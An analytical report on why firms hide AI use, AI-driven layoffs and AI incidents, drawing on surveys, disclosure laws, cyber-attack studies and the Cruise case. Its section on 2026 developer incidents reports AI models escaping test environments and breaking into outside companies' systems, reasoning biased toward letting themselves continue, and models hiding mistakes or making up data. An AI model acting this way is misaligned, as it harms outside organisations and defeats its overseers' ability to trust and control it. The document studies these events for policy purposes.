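Amazon's layoff notices and a memo from its chief executive are not enough to show that it concealed job cuts caused by AI. *CEOs Look to AI to Replace Workers* reports that the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in the memo that generative AI and AI agents would let the company reduce its corporate workforce within the next few years. Amazon also filed layoff notices in New York without ticking the box for automation. But the memo was a forecast, and a company can expect AI to replace staff later while cutting jobs now for another reason. Showing concealment would require evidence that AI had taken over the work of the people named in those notices.

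AI may also have caused few of these layoffs. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market analytics firm Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* that "we are not seeing" mass replacement of workers in the labor data. If she is right, the almost empty boxes in New York's data would be accurate, and much of the national count would reflect what companies like to tell investors. But she was talking about mass replacement, and a few thousand jobs lost to AI in New York could easily be missing from both her data and the state's.

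An unclear form, legal caution and the small number of employers who named AI in 2025 can together explain most of the contrast. Some employers may still have hidden AI's role because they feared backlash, but New York's count of zero is weak evidence that they did.

### New reporting laws

California and Connecticut both passed laws in 2026 that will produce more data on AI and job cuts. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951, which requires California employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the law does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties. It takes effect in July 2027. Giella adds that the state must publish a quarterly summary of these job losses and study AI's effect on hiring and the workplace.

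Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, requires employers to say in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. It also requires them to tell job applicants when AI plays a part in hiring decisions.

Comparing notices from Connecticut and New York could help explain why companies leave New York's AI box empty. If a company names AI on its Connecticut notices but leaves the New York box empty for similar jobs, the likely reason is the form or the law, since its customers and investors are the same in both states. If it names AI to investors but on neither state's form, the reason remains unclear. It is too early to make this comparison because Connecticut employers have had only about two months to file under the new law.

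All three states still rely on layoff notices, which miss gradual change. A broader New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would ask for annual reports from publicly traded companies and from businesses with more than 50 employees. In New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), its sponsors list what employers would report:

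- Workers displaced and hours cut because of AI
- Jobs created and hours added because of AI
- Posts left unfilled because of AI
- What the business uses AI for, and how people oversee it

By late August, the legislature had passed the bill and its supporters were urging Hochul to sign it. It would cover a publisher that never replaces the illustrators who leave. The labor department would publish an analysis by industry, region and business size, so readers could learn that publishers had cut art jobs, but not which publishers. That should reduce employers' fear of customer backlash. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed a similar but narrower federal law, which would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs.

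### Staff who hide AI from their employers

Employers can report only the AI use they know about, and employees often hide theirs. *Why your employees are lying about using AI* (Redelinghuys, 2026) cites global research by the accounting firm KPMG in which 57% of employees admitted hiding their AI use and presenting the results as their own work. Close to half used AI in ways that broke company policy.

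The 57% combines two kinds of behaviour that can be very different, though Redelinghuys, who works for the security company TrendAI, treats the figure as active concealment. An employee who denies using a chatbot when a manager asks is hiding something, but one who puts his name on a memo that a chatbot drafted may never have thought about whether to mention it. The second case is closer to that of the freelancers who disclosed AI only if a client asked. The 57% is good evidence that managers often don't know how their staff produced a piece of work, but weaker evidence of why they don't know.

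Two interview studies from 2026 suggest why some workers hide their use of AI. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 office workers who used generative AI at least once a week. Many people hide AI use for fear of losing credibility, which is consistent with the trust penalty that Schilke and Reimann measured. But these workers also took pride in hiding it, because they saw removing the telltale signs of AI from a text as proof of their expertise. The study excluded people whose employers prohibited these tools, so getting round a ban is unlikely to explain this behaviour.

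Hiding AI use also hurt the workers, who learned a good deal about using AI from colleagues. When someone conceals a useful method, colleagues can't copy it or point out mistakes in it.

*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) examines 1,250 interviews about AI at work, each 10 to 15 minutes long and conducted by an AI system built by Anthropic. The researchers used a language model to identify passages about what AI can obscure in a person's work, and whether the person resisted this or let it happen. They grouped the results by whether AI obscured who somebody was or what they had done.

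| What AI could obscure | Cases where workers let it | Cases where they resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Whose voice the work has, and who can answer for it | 464 | 344 |
| How much knowledge, attention and effort went into it | 822 | 50 |

Workers resisted in 43% of first-row cases and 6% of second-row cases, excluding cases where they did both. They rewrote AI drafts to sound like themselves, and scientists checked references before putting their names to the work. They were much less troubled when AI hid how little work they had done. One software developer had AI do "all the work" while appearing to lead the project.

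The 822 cases may include workers who let AI obscure their effort without meaning to deceive anyone. The participants also came from online platforms for paid tasks and had agreed to discuss AI with an AI, so they may be unusually comfortable with it. But when two people classified 50 of the interviews by hand, both found the same difference between the two groups.

The second row matters most for official data. To say how many jobs AI has replaced, an employer needs to know how long each task takes with and without it, and that is what workers most readily let AI hide. Redelinghuys also cites a survey by the consultancy BCG in which 42% of frontline employees worldwide said AI saved them at least one working day a week. If some of them don't tell their employers, those employers may keep paying for five days of work that now takes four. Neither a layoff notice nor a report on AI's effects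 would record the change.

### What a survey of managers can miss

A McKinsey analysis cited by Xia and colleagues found that senior executives significantly underestimated how much their staff used AI in daily work. An official survey that relies on such executives will therefore undercount AI users, even if they all answer honestly.

Suppose staff use AI at 60 of 100 firms. The managers who fill in the survey know about it at 45 of those firms, and five of those managers deny it because they fear the answer will become public. The survey then counts 40 firms as AI users.

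| | Firms |
|---|---|
| Staff use AI | 60 |
| The manager knows | 45 |
| The manager reports it | 40 |

A promise of confidentiality could raise the result from 40 to at most 45, because only five managers know about the AI use and deny it. Even those five may worry that a lawyer could one day compare their survey answers with what the company told its customers. The other 15 managers, like the uninformed managers in Dye's model, cannot reveal what they don't know. Confidentiality weakens the motive to hide AI use from customers but does little about employees who hide it from their bosses.

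The wording of the survey question can change the measured adoption rate more than any of this. A publisher that uses AI only for emails will truthfully answer no if asked whether it uses AI to make its products, but yes if asked whether it uses AI in any part of the business. Suppose ten of 100 firms use AI to make their products and eight others use it only in the office. Switching from the narrow question to the broad one would raise the measured rate from 10% to 18%, even though no firm had changed how it uses AI.

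Such a change could also hide a drop in AI use. If a backlash had made three of the ten firms stop using AI in the same year, the rate would still rise, from 10% to 15%. Statisticians can measure how much of the jump comes from the wording by putting both questions to similar groups of firms for a while.

### Indirect questions

People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. Someone who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it from an interviewer. Indirect questions reduce this bias because they let researchers estimate AI use across the whole group without being able to tell what any one person has admitted.

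One way to measure hidden AI use is to have each employee flip a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" doesn't reveal whether someone hides their AI use, because the coin may have caused it. About half of the group will say "yes" because of the coin, so if 70% say "yes" in total, the other 20 percentage points come from the half who answered truthfully. The true rate is then 20 out of 50, or 40%. If only 25% of a similar group admit to hidden AI use when asked directly, the difference of 15 percentage points is an estimate of under-reporting.

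In another method, the list experiment, researchers randomly divide people into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked late last week", and says how many are true without saying which. The second group does the same with those four and a fifth, "I used AI for a task and did not tell my manager". If the first group averages 1.8 true statements and the second 2.2, the fifth statement must be true for about 40% of people.

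Both methods need large samples because they protect people by adding noise to their answers. With 500 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the list experiment's estimate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about four for the direct question. A small survey could therefore miss substantial under-reporting, or appear to find some where there was none.

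A simpler approach is to ask people how many of their colleagues use AI. People have less reason to lie about their colleagues' use than about their own, though they also know less about it. If 40% of respondents say they use AI but estimate that 65% of their colleagues do, some may be hiding their own use out of shame, or they may be overestimating their colleagues' use. Colleagues who constantly talk about AI are easy to remember, which could raise the estimate, while those who hide their use well would lower it.

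None of these methods solves the problem of managers not knowing whether their staff use AI. A better design would ask employees indirect questions and managers direct ones at the same firms. Repeating the survey before and after a backlash, and comparing the results with those from firms in an industry with less backlash, could show whether employees had stopped using AI or had only stopped mentioning it to the people who fill in the official forms.

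## Whether firms report AI incidents

Thousands of firms use AI every day, so even a poor survey will pick up some of that use. But an AI incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, may happen only once, and the only full record may be on one company's servers. Suppose the greeting-card publisher's support chatbot sends a customer somebody else's home address. The customer knows that something went wrong, but only the publisher can tell from its logs whether it happened once or 4,000 times.

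A publisher that fears a backlash over AI pictures can stop making them. After a chatbot leak, it can switch off the chatbot, but it can't undo the leak and must still decide whether to disclose it. Disclosure also costs more when the harm is greater. Labeling a card as AI-made may lose some sales, while disclosing a serious leak can bring lawsuits and investigations, so firms have the most reason to hide the incidents that outsiders most need to know about.

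### Cyber-attacks that companies kept from investors

Cyber-attacks raise the same problem and have a longer record. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, summarises their 2018 study of attacks that listed American companies had hidden. They collected 276 attacks that hit 156 companies between 2010 and 2015 and identified who had revealed each one.

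An attack counted as disclosed if the company had announced it by the time outsiders discovered it (143 cases). It counted as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days before an outsider revealed it (47 cases). The outsider was sometimes a customer whose data the hackers had taken and sometimes the hackers themselves. In the remaining 86 cases, an outsider revealed the attack and the company called it immaterial or ignored the report.

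Companies' shares fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market in the month after they disclosed an attack, and by 3.6% when an outsider exposed an attack they had withheld. The researchers conclude that managers disclose minor attacks and withhold serious ones. Withheld attacks also scored slightly higher on a severity index that doesn't depend on share prices, averaging 4.9 out of 10 compared with 4.3 for disclosed attacks.

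Part of the larger fall could be a penalty for being exposed, as investors mark down companies whose managers they no longer trust. Among the 38 companies that put a figure on their losses, withholding was associated with an extra fall of about 2.3 percentage points after adjusting for the damage, but the estimate is uncertain because there were so few companies. The comparison may also be distorted because a theft of 40 million card numbers is harder to hide than a theft of 400, so the withheld attacks that came to light may have been worse than those that never did.

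### How much suspicion makes a manager talk

The researchers used Dye's theory of silence to estimate when managers disclose attacks. If a company says nothing, investors reduce its value by the average loss from a hidden attack, multiplied by the chance that it is hiding one. The manager compares that reduction with what the company would lose by admitting the attack.

The researchers assumed that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and a cutoff, above which managers keep quiet. The cutoff is then twice the average loss of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Withheld attacks cost 3.56% on average, so silence and disclosure cost the same at the cutoff when

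chance of a hidden attack × 3.56% = 1.44%.

This works out to investors seeing about a 40% chance that a silent company is hiding an attack. At that level, silence costs any company 1.44%, so a manager would admit an attack if doing so cost the company 1%, but not if it cost 5%. If investors put the chance at only 10%, silence would cost at most 0.36%, and managers would admit only trivial attacks. Investors rarely have grounds to suspect a particular company as strongly as 40%, so serious attacks go unreported.

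The 40% figure is rough, because other assumptions in the study give results from 20% to 69% for a typical attack. The theory also leaves out the chance that an outsider will find the attack later. That chance seems to matter, since companies that withheld news of attacks had about 10 financial analysts following them on average, compared with 14 at companies that disclosed, and had weaker internal controls.

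Legal duties to report attacks may also make companies less likely to withhold them. Companies incorporated in states that required them to report certain breaches to the attorney general withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% elsewhere, although the difference could be due to chance. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that insiders traded on their knowledge of attacks their companies were withholding, and did so less where state law clearly required a report.

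A company that suffers a cyber-attack is at least partly a victim. Customers have more reason to blame a company when its own chatbot or driverless car does the damage, so it should have an even stronger incentive not to report the incident.

### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She was badly injured but survived.

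Cruise briefed regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said that the company had shown it only part of the video and had not disclosed the dragging, which it learned about from another government agency. Cruise gave a different account, based on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for the boards of Cruise and General Motors. According to the investigators, staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but did not mention it. Fortune (2024) adds that streaming problems kept regulators from seeing that part, which Cruise discovered only later.

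Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive regulators in those briefings. It found that some employees knew about the dragging but did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the crash, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Those colleagues found out while watching the video with officials. Cruise's leaders were focused on making sure journalists knew that their taxi had not caused the first collision, and they did not correct the public account after they learned what the full video showed.

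Cruise's original written report of the accident left out the dragging. In December 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services, ordered the company to explain the omission. The commission also said Cruise had given it no video, according to InsideEVs.

The DMV had already suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, citing both the safety of the cars and misrepresentation. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, and Cruise replaced its senior managers. In November 2024, the Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

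Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had given a fuller account on 3 October, because the DMV also objected to the driving itself. But it would have avoided the charge of misrepresentation and the false report. The case also shows why intention is a poor test of concealment. Someone at Cruise knew the most important fact, but the people speaking to regulators did not learn it in time, and the executives who could have corrected the story were thinking about the press.

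### Which AI developers spoke first in 2026

In 2026, four American AI developers had to decide whether to disclose that their models had entered the systems of real companies during tests of hacking ability.

| Developer | Who told the public first | When the developer confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, the victim, which did not know whose model it was | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | 30 July |
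| Meta | The news site The Information | 5 August |
| Google | *The Wall Street Journal* | 18 September |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported in July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the cause the following week. OpenAI could not have kept the break-in quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced it, but it did disclose whose models were responsible, which Hugging Face had not known.

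OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach was thin, and Forlini (2026) contrasted it with Hugging Face's 23-page report in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. By the end of July, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had seen signs of trouble beforehand.

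OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The company began the review on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could have kept quiet, at least for a while, with little risk that either would complain.

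Meta and Google confirmed their incidents after journalists reported them. In a statement in ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests. Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's and Google's models got out. It told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google's incidents dated from May, and Google publicly confirmed them roughly seven weeks after that notice.

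Meta and Google did not deny anything when asked, so outsiders can at most accuse them of hiding their incidents by staying silent. Google said it had contacted the affected organisations, and it may have wanted to finish doing so before making an announcement. The sequence of events still suggests that the two companies were not planning to announce their incidents as quickly as Anthropic did. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they would have announced them eventually.

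Anthropic had reasons besides candour to disclose first. It presents itself as a cautious developer, and its statement contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's. Discovery was also more likely because Irregular, which worked for several developers, knew about all the incidents connected with its tests. Sanchirico argued more generally that secrets are harder to keep when several parties must keep them.

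### What the first accounts got wrong

Even a prompt and voluntary disclosure can mislead. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let them continue and that it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed.

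Anthropic's first search had also missed an incident from January. Staff found the relevant records in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If METR had not needed the records, Anthropic might never have learned of the January incident, so here too a firm could fail to report an incident because it did not know about it.

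Outside testers can disclose incidents themselves. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Because the institute had its own record of the test, it did not have to wait for Anthropic to release one.

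In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases, in which models hid mistakes or made up data, and set out how it would report such cases in future (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Ten days later, Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, many not yet public.

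The tens of thousands of incidents include failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave, and most are not known to have done real harm. Comparing that total with the six published cases therefore can't show how much serious harm goes unreported, unless we also know how many of the unpublished incidents were as serious as the published ones.

A raw count of incidents can also make a more careful developer look worse. A company that examines a million test runs will find more problems than one that examines a thousand, even if its models behave better. If customers or politicians punish companies for the number of incidents they report, companies can improve their record by examining fewer runs, just as a publisher can avoid learning that its freelancers use AI by not asking them.

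### Databases that depend on the news

Researchers often use public databases to count AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, takes submissions from the public, mostly supported by news articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news. Both can include only what somebody has made public. Such a database would not have listed Google's May incidents until September, or Anthropic's January incident until the company found it eight months later.

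The missing entries also distort the mix of incidents. Suppose firms have 100 incidents, of which 20 are severe. They disclose 40 of the 80 minor ones and two of the severe ones, and journalists uncover another four severe ones. The database then lists 46 incidents, of which 13% are severe, compared with the true share of 20%. If journalists had uncovered 12 severe incidents instead of four, the share would be 26%, which is too high. Nobody can correct for this without knowing how many incidents firms didn't disclose and journalists didn't find.

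Trends in the number of reported incidents are also hard to interpret. A backlash makes AI failures more newsworthy, so reporters look for them and add to the count, but it also gives firms more reason to stay silent, which lowers it. Reports could therefore stay flat while both incidents and concealment rise sharply. These databases are useful for learning how AI systems fail, because each entry describes a real event, but they are a weak basis for saying how often AI fails or which company has the worst record.

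### Models that stay inside the company

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources described a debate in which some employees wanted to reserve future models for internal use and others wanted to stop training new ones.

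OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

Keeping a model internal is only partial restraint. The company gives up selling access to the model, which removes the risk that a customer will misuse it, but can still use the model for research or to write software.

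A model that a company never sells can also harm people outside the company. An unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face breach. If it had been on sale, outside researchers could have tested it and customers could have reported odd behaviour. When a company keeps a model internal, employees and invited testers are almost the only people who can find its faults, and the company controls what they may publish.

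A company that openly announces such a policy isn't hiding the model's existence, but the policy makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the model does. The effect on incident reporting is much the same as if the company had hidden the work. Backlash is also not obviously the motive, since the employees Mills describes feared the models themselves, and some also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

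OpenAI's decision in September to pause training on its most capable models is a clearer case of restraint, because it stopped an activity rather than just changing who could see it. The pause came after weeks of damaging disclosures, which fits the argument that exposure makes firms hold back. But the pause would last only until OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards, and outsiders could not independently confirm that training had stopped.

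### What pilots and hospitals report when they have protection

Aviation regulators faced the same problem decades ago. A pilot who admits a mistake may lose his licence, but if he hides it, other pilots can't learn from it. The United States therefore set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

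That total shows that people use the system, but not that they would have kept quiet without it. Denmark is a better comparison because its law changed. From 2001, Danish air traffic controllers could report their own errors confidentially and without punishment, and they could be penalized for not reporting. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a handbook by an aviation industry group, gives the results for the first year.

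| Danish air traffic control | Year before | First year of protection |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 15 | 980 |
| Aircraft that came too close together | 15 | 40 to 50 |

The second row is more informative because controllers had always been supposed to report aircraft that came too close, whereas most of the 980 reports concerned events that nobody had previously bothered to record. Recorded near misses tripled, though flying was probably no more dangerous. If near misses were no more frequent than before, controllers had previously been reporting only about a third of them. The change combined protection with a duty to report, so we can't tell from the figures which contributed more to the increase.

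Hospitals have had less success in getting staff to report harm. American law has protected certain reports to patient safety organisations since 2005, and hospitals run their own internal systems for reporting harm to patients. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared those systems with an independent review of medical records and found that staff had reported only 14% of the events in which care harmed a patient.

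Staff failed to report harmful events mainly because they did not see them as something to report, rather than out of fear. This was true of about 61% of all the harmful events, or roughly 70% of the unreported ones, often because staff thought of the harm as an expected side effect. Protection does not solve this problem, so a hospital needs a clear list of reportable events and someone to check the records from time to time, as the inspector general did.

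Either problem could arise with AI. The Cruise employees who knew about the dragging might have used a confidential channel outside the company. An employee who sees a chatbot give a customer bad advice may not think of it as an incident. Confidentiality also removes one reason for companies to be careful, because customers cannot leave a company over an incident if nobody outside the reporting system can link it to that company. This matters less in aviation, partly because the FAA inspects airlines and the authorities investigate crashes publicly, whatever the confidential reports contain.

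### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful AI models to report some incidents. The laws would not cover the publisher's chatbot or a driverless taxi company that trained no such model.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
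| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A yearly report by the office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, although officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. A developer can therefore report an incident to the state without telling its customers, which gives it less reason to hide the incident from officials, just as confidentiality gives survey respondents less reason to hide their AI use. SB 53 also protects employees who raise certain serious concerns. Members of the public can submit reports too, so a victim such as Hugging Face would not have to wait for the developer to report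 an incident.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- Loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
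- A model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

On the published facts, the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google probably meet none of these tests. The models entered other companies' systems, but nobody reported an injury, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal what they had done. OpenAI's breach comes closer to meeting the fourth test because its models escaped their test environment, but lawyers would have to judge whether they deceived the company in the sense the law intends. Most of what the public learned about AI incidents in 2026 therefore came from victims, journalists, outside testers and voluntary statements, and California's law may not have required the developers to report it.

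A high reporting threshold keeps trivial reports from overwhelming officials, but it also means they hear little about near misses and minor events, which Danish air traffic controllers reported far more often once the law protected them. The developer holds the logs, so it is usually the first to judge whether an event meets the threshold. Companies that suffered cyber-attacks had the same discretion, and many said their attacks were immaterial.

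SB 53 also covers models that developers never release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept its strongest model in-house, the office would still receive a summary of the company's risk assessment, but it would not receive the underlying records, and the public would not see the summary.

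## Disclosure rules and their effect on hidden use

The incident laws cover rare events at a few developers, while most hidden AI use is ordinary, such as an unlabelled picture on a greeting card. A rule can get firms to disclose that use only by changing what they gain from hiding it. A firm loses less by hiding AI use than by disclosing it when the detection probability multiplied by the exposure penalty is less than the disclosure penalty. Lawmakers can change that comparison in four ways.

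| Lever | What it changes |
|---|---|
| A duty to disclose | Silence becomes an offence, so exposure costs more |
| Better detection | Exposure becomes more likely |
| A penalty for hiding | Exposure costs more, by an amount lawmakers choose |
| Confidential reporting | Honesty costs less, because customers don't hear the answer |

A firm that no longer gains from hiding its AI use can disclose it or stop using AI. It will disclose if using AI openly earns more than not using it. In the model by Wu and colleagues, a penalty just large enough to end hiding made about half of the hidden users stop using AI and the rest disclose it.

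### What the labelling laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. The table summarises the main labelling duties, and the European Commission's *Article 50* gives the official text.

| Who | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | It is obvious |
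| Provider of a system that generates content | Mark the output so that software can recognise it | Help with standard editing |
| Deployer that publishes a deepfake | Disclose that AI made or altered it | Evidently artistic or fictional works need only an unobtrusive notice |
| Deployer that publishes text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI wrote or altered it | Somebody reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility |

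The 2026 amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, gave providers of existing systems four extra months, until 2 December, to add the machine-readable marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), offers firms a standard way to comply.

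Much of the AI use that customers dislike falls outside these duties. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, content counts as a deepfake only if it resembles something that exists or plausibly could, and falsely appears authentic, so a greeting-card publisher would not have to label an AI cartoon of a bear. A newspaper can also leave an AI-written article unlabelled if an editor has checked its substance, not just its spelling, and the paper takes responsibility for it. Many of the undisclosed articles in the American newspaper audit might therefore have been legal in Europe.

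The Commission's guidance does rule out one way to hide AI use. A company remains a deployer when contractors or freelancers run the AI on its behalf and under its control. A publisher could not avoid a labelling duty just by handing its image generator to a freelancer, though it is less clear whether the duty would apply if it bought finished pictures from an independent studio.

New York's narrower law has, since 9 June 2026, required advertisers to "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated figure that looks like a real person. *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the actors' union was the law's biggest supporter and that advertising agencies strongly opposed it. The law exempts audio advertisements and AI used only for translation. Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated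 “Synthetic Performers”* notes that the law doesn't specify what the disclosure must say or look like.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and can mark a post as suspected AI content even if the person who posted it didn't disclose that they used AI.

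These laws are too new to provide good evidence on compliance. New York City has had a disclosure law for hiring software since 2023, and its record is discouraging.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. These employers must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether the tool favours people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity, and post a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool.

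For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight can conclude that it has nothing to publish.

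The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that met this test, but 9% if 200 did. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has interpreted the law in its own favor, or is breaking it. The law has therefore created the same kind of uncertainty that lets firms safely stay silent in Dye's theory.

Employers could also use this discretion selectively. An employer that disliked the result of an audit it had commissioned would have a reason to reconsider whether the rules covered its tool.

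The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The law firm also says the department was reviewing audits that companies had already posted. If so, its reviews did not cover employers that had disclosed nothing.

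Consumer Reports' *New Research* found that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. An applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her has no reason to complain about a missing audit.

The EU partly addresses the problem of employers deciding privately that a rule doesn't cover them. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. A provider that considers its system exempt must still register it and document its reasoning, which national authorities can request. This would create a record of the exemption decision, which Local Law 144 does not. But the record depends on the software's maker, not the employer, and the high-risk rules for hiring tools don't apply until December 2027.

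Governments also have trouble tracking their own use of AI. A state audit raised concerns about New York City's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may be using more tools or just reporting them more fully.

### Where better detection helps

In the model by Wu and colleagues, hiding ends once detection is accurate enough, even without a penalty. Machine-readable marks could provide that accuracy for ordinary users, because the AI provider adds them without needing the firm's cooperation. The newspaper audit shows that software can estimate hidden use across thousands of articles at low cost.

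A firm that wants to hide its AI use can try to defeat either method by taking a screenshot of a picture to strip out the metadata, having someone rewrite the text, or using a downloadable model with the marking switched off. Better detection should therefore work best against firms that simply haven't bothered to disclose, and worst against firms with a lot to lose. It may also harm people who used no AI. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human work, an illustrator who publishes 200 drawings can expect two false accusations.

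Many uses of AI leave no trace that outsiders can detect. A rejected applicant receives the same email whether a person or a program ranked her, and a finished advertisement doesn't show whether AI planned it. To find these uses, investigators have to ask questions inside the firm. In response to the comptroller, New York City's department agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can inspect premises, examine records and ask staff for explanations. Evidence from staff exposed much of the AI use at book publishers, which readers could not have detected from the books.

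### How large a penalty would have to be

If a fine is added to the exposure penalty, disclosing becomes cheaper than hiding when

fine > disclosure penalty ÷ detection probability − exposure penalty.

Suppose labelling a synthetic actor would cost an advertiser $10,000 in sales, being caught without a label would cost $30,000, and the chance of being caught is 10%. Hiding the actor's origin then costs $3,000 on average. A fine for those caught would have to exceed $70,000 to make labelling cheaper than hiding.

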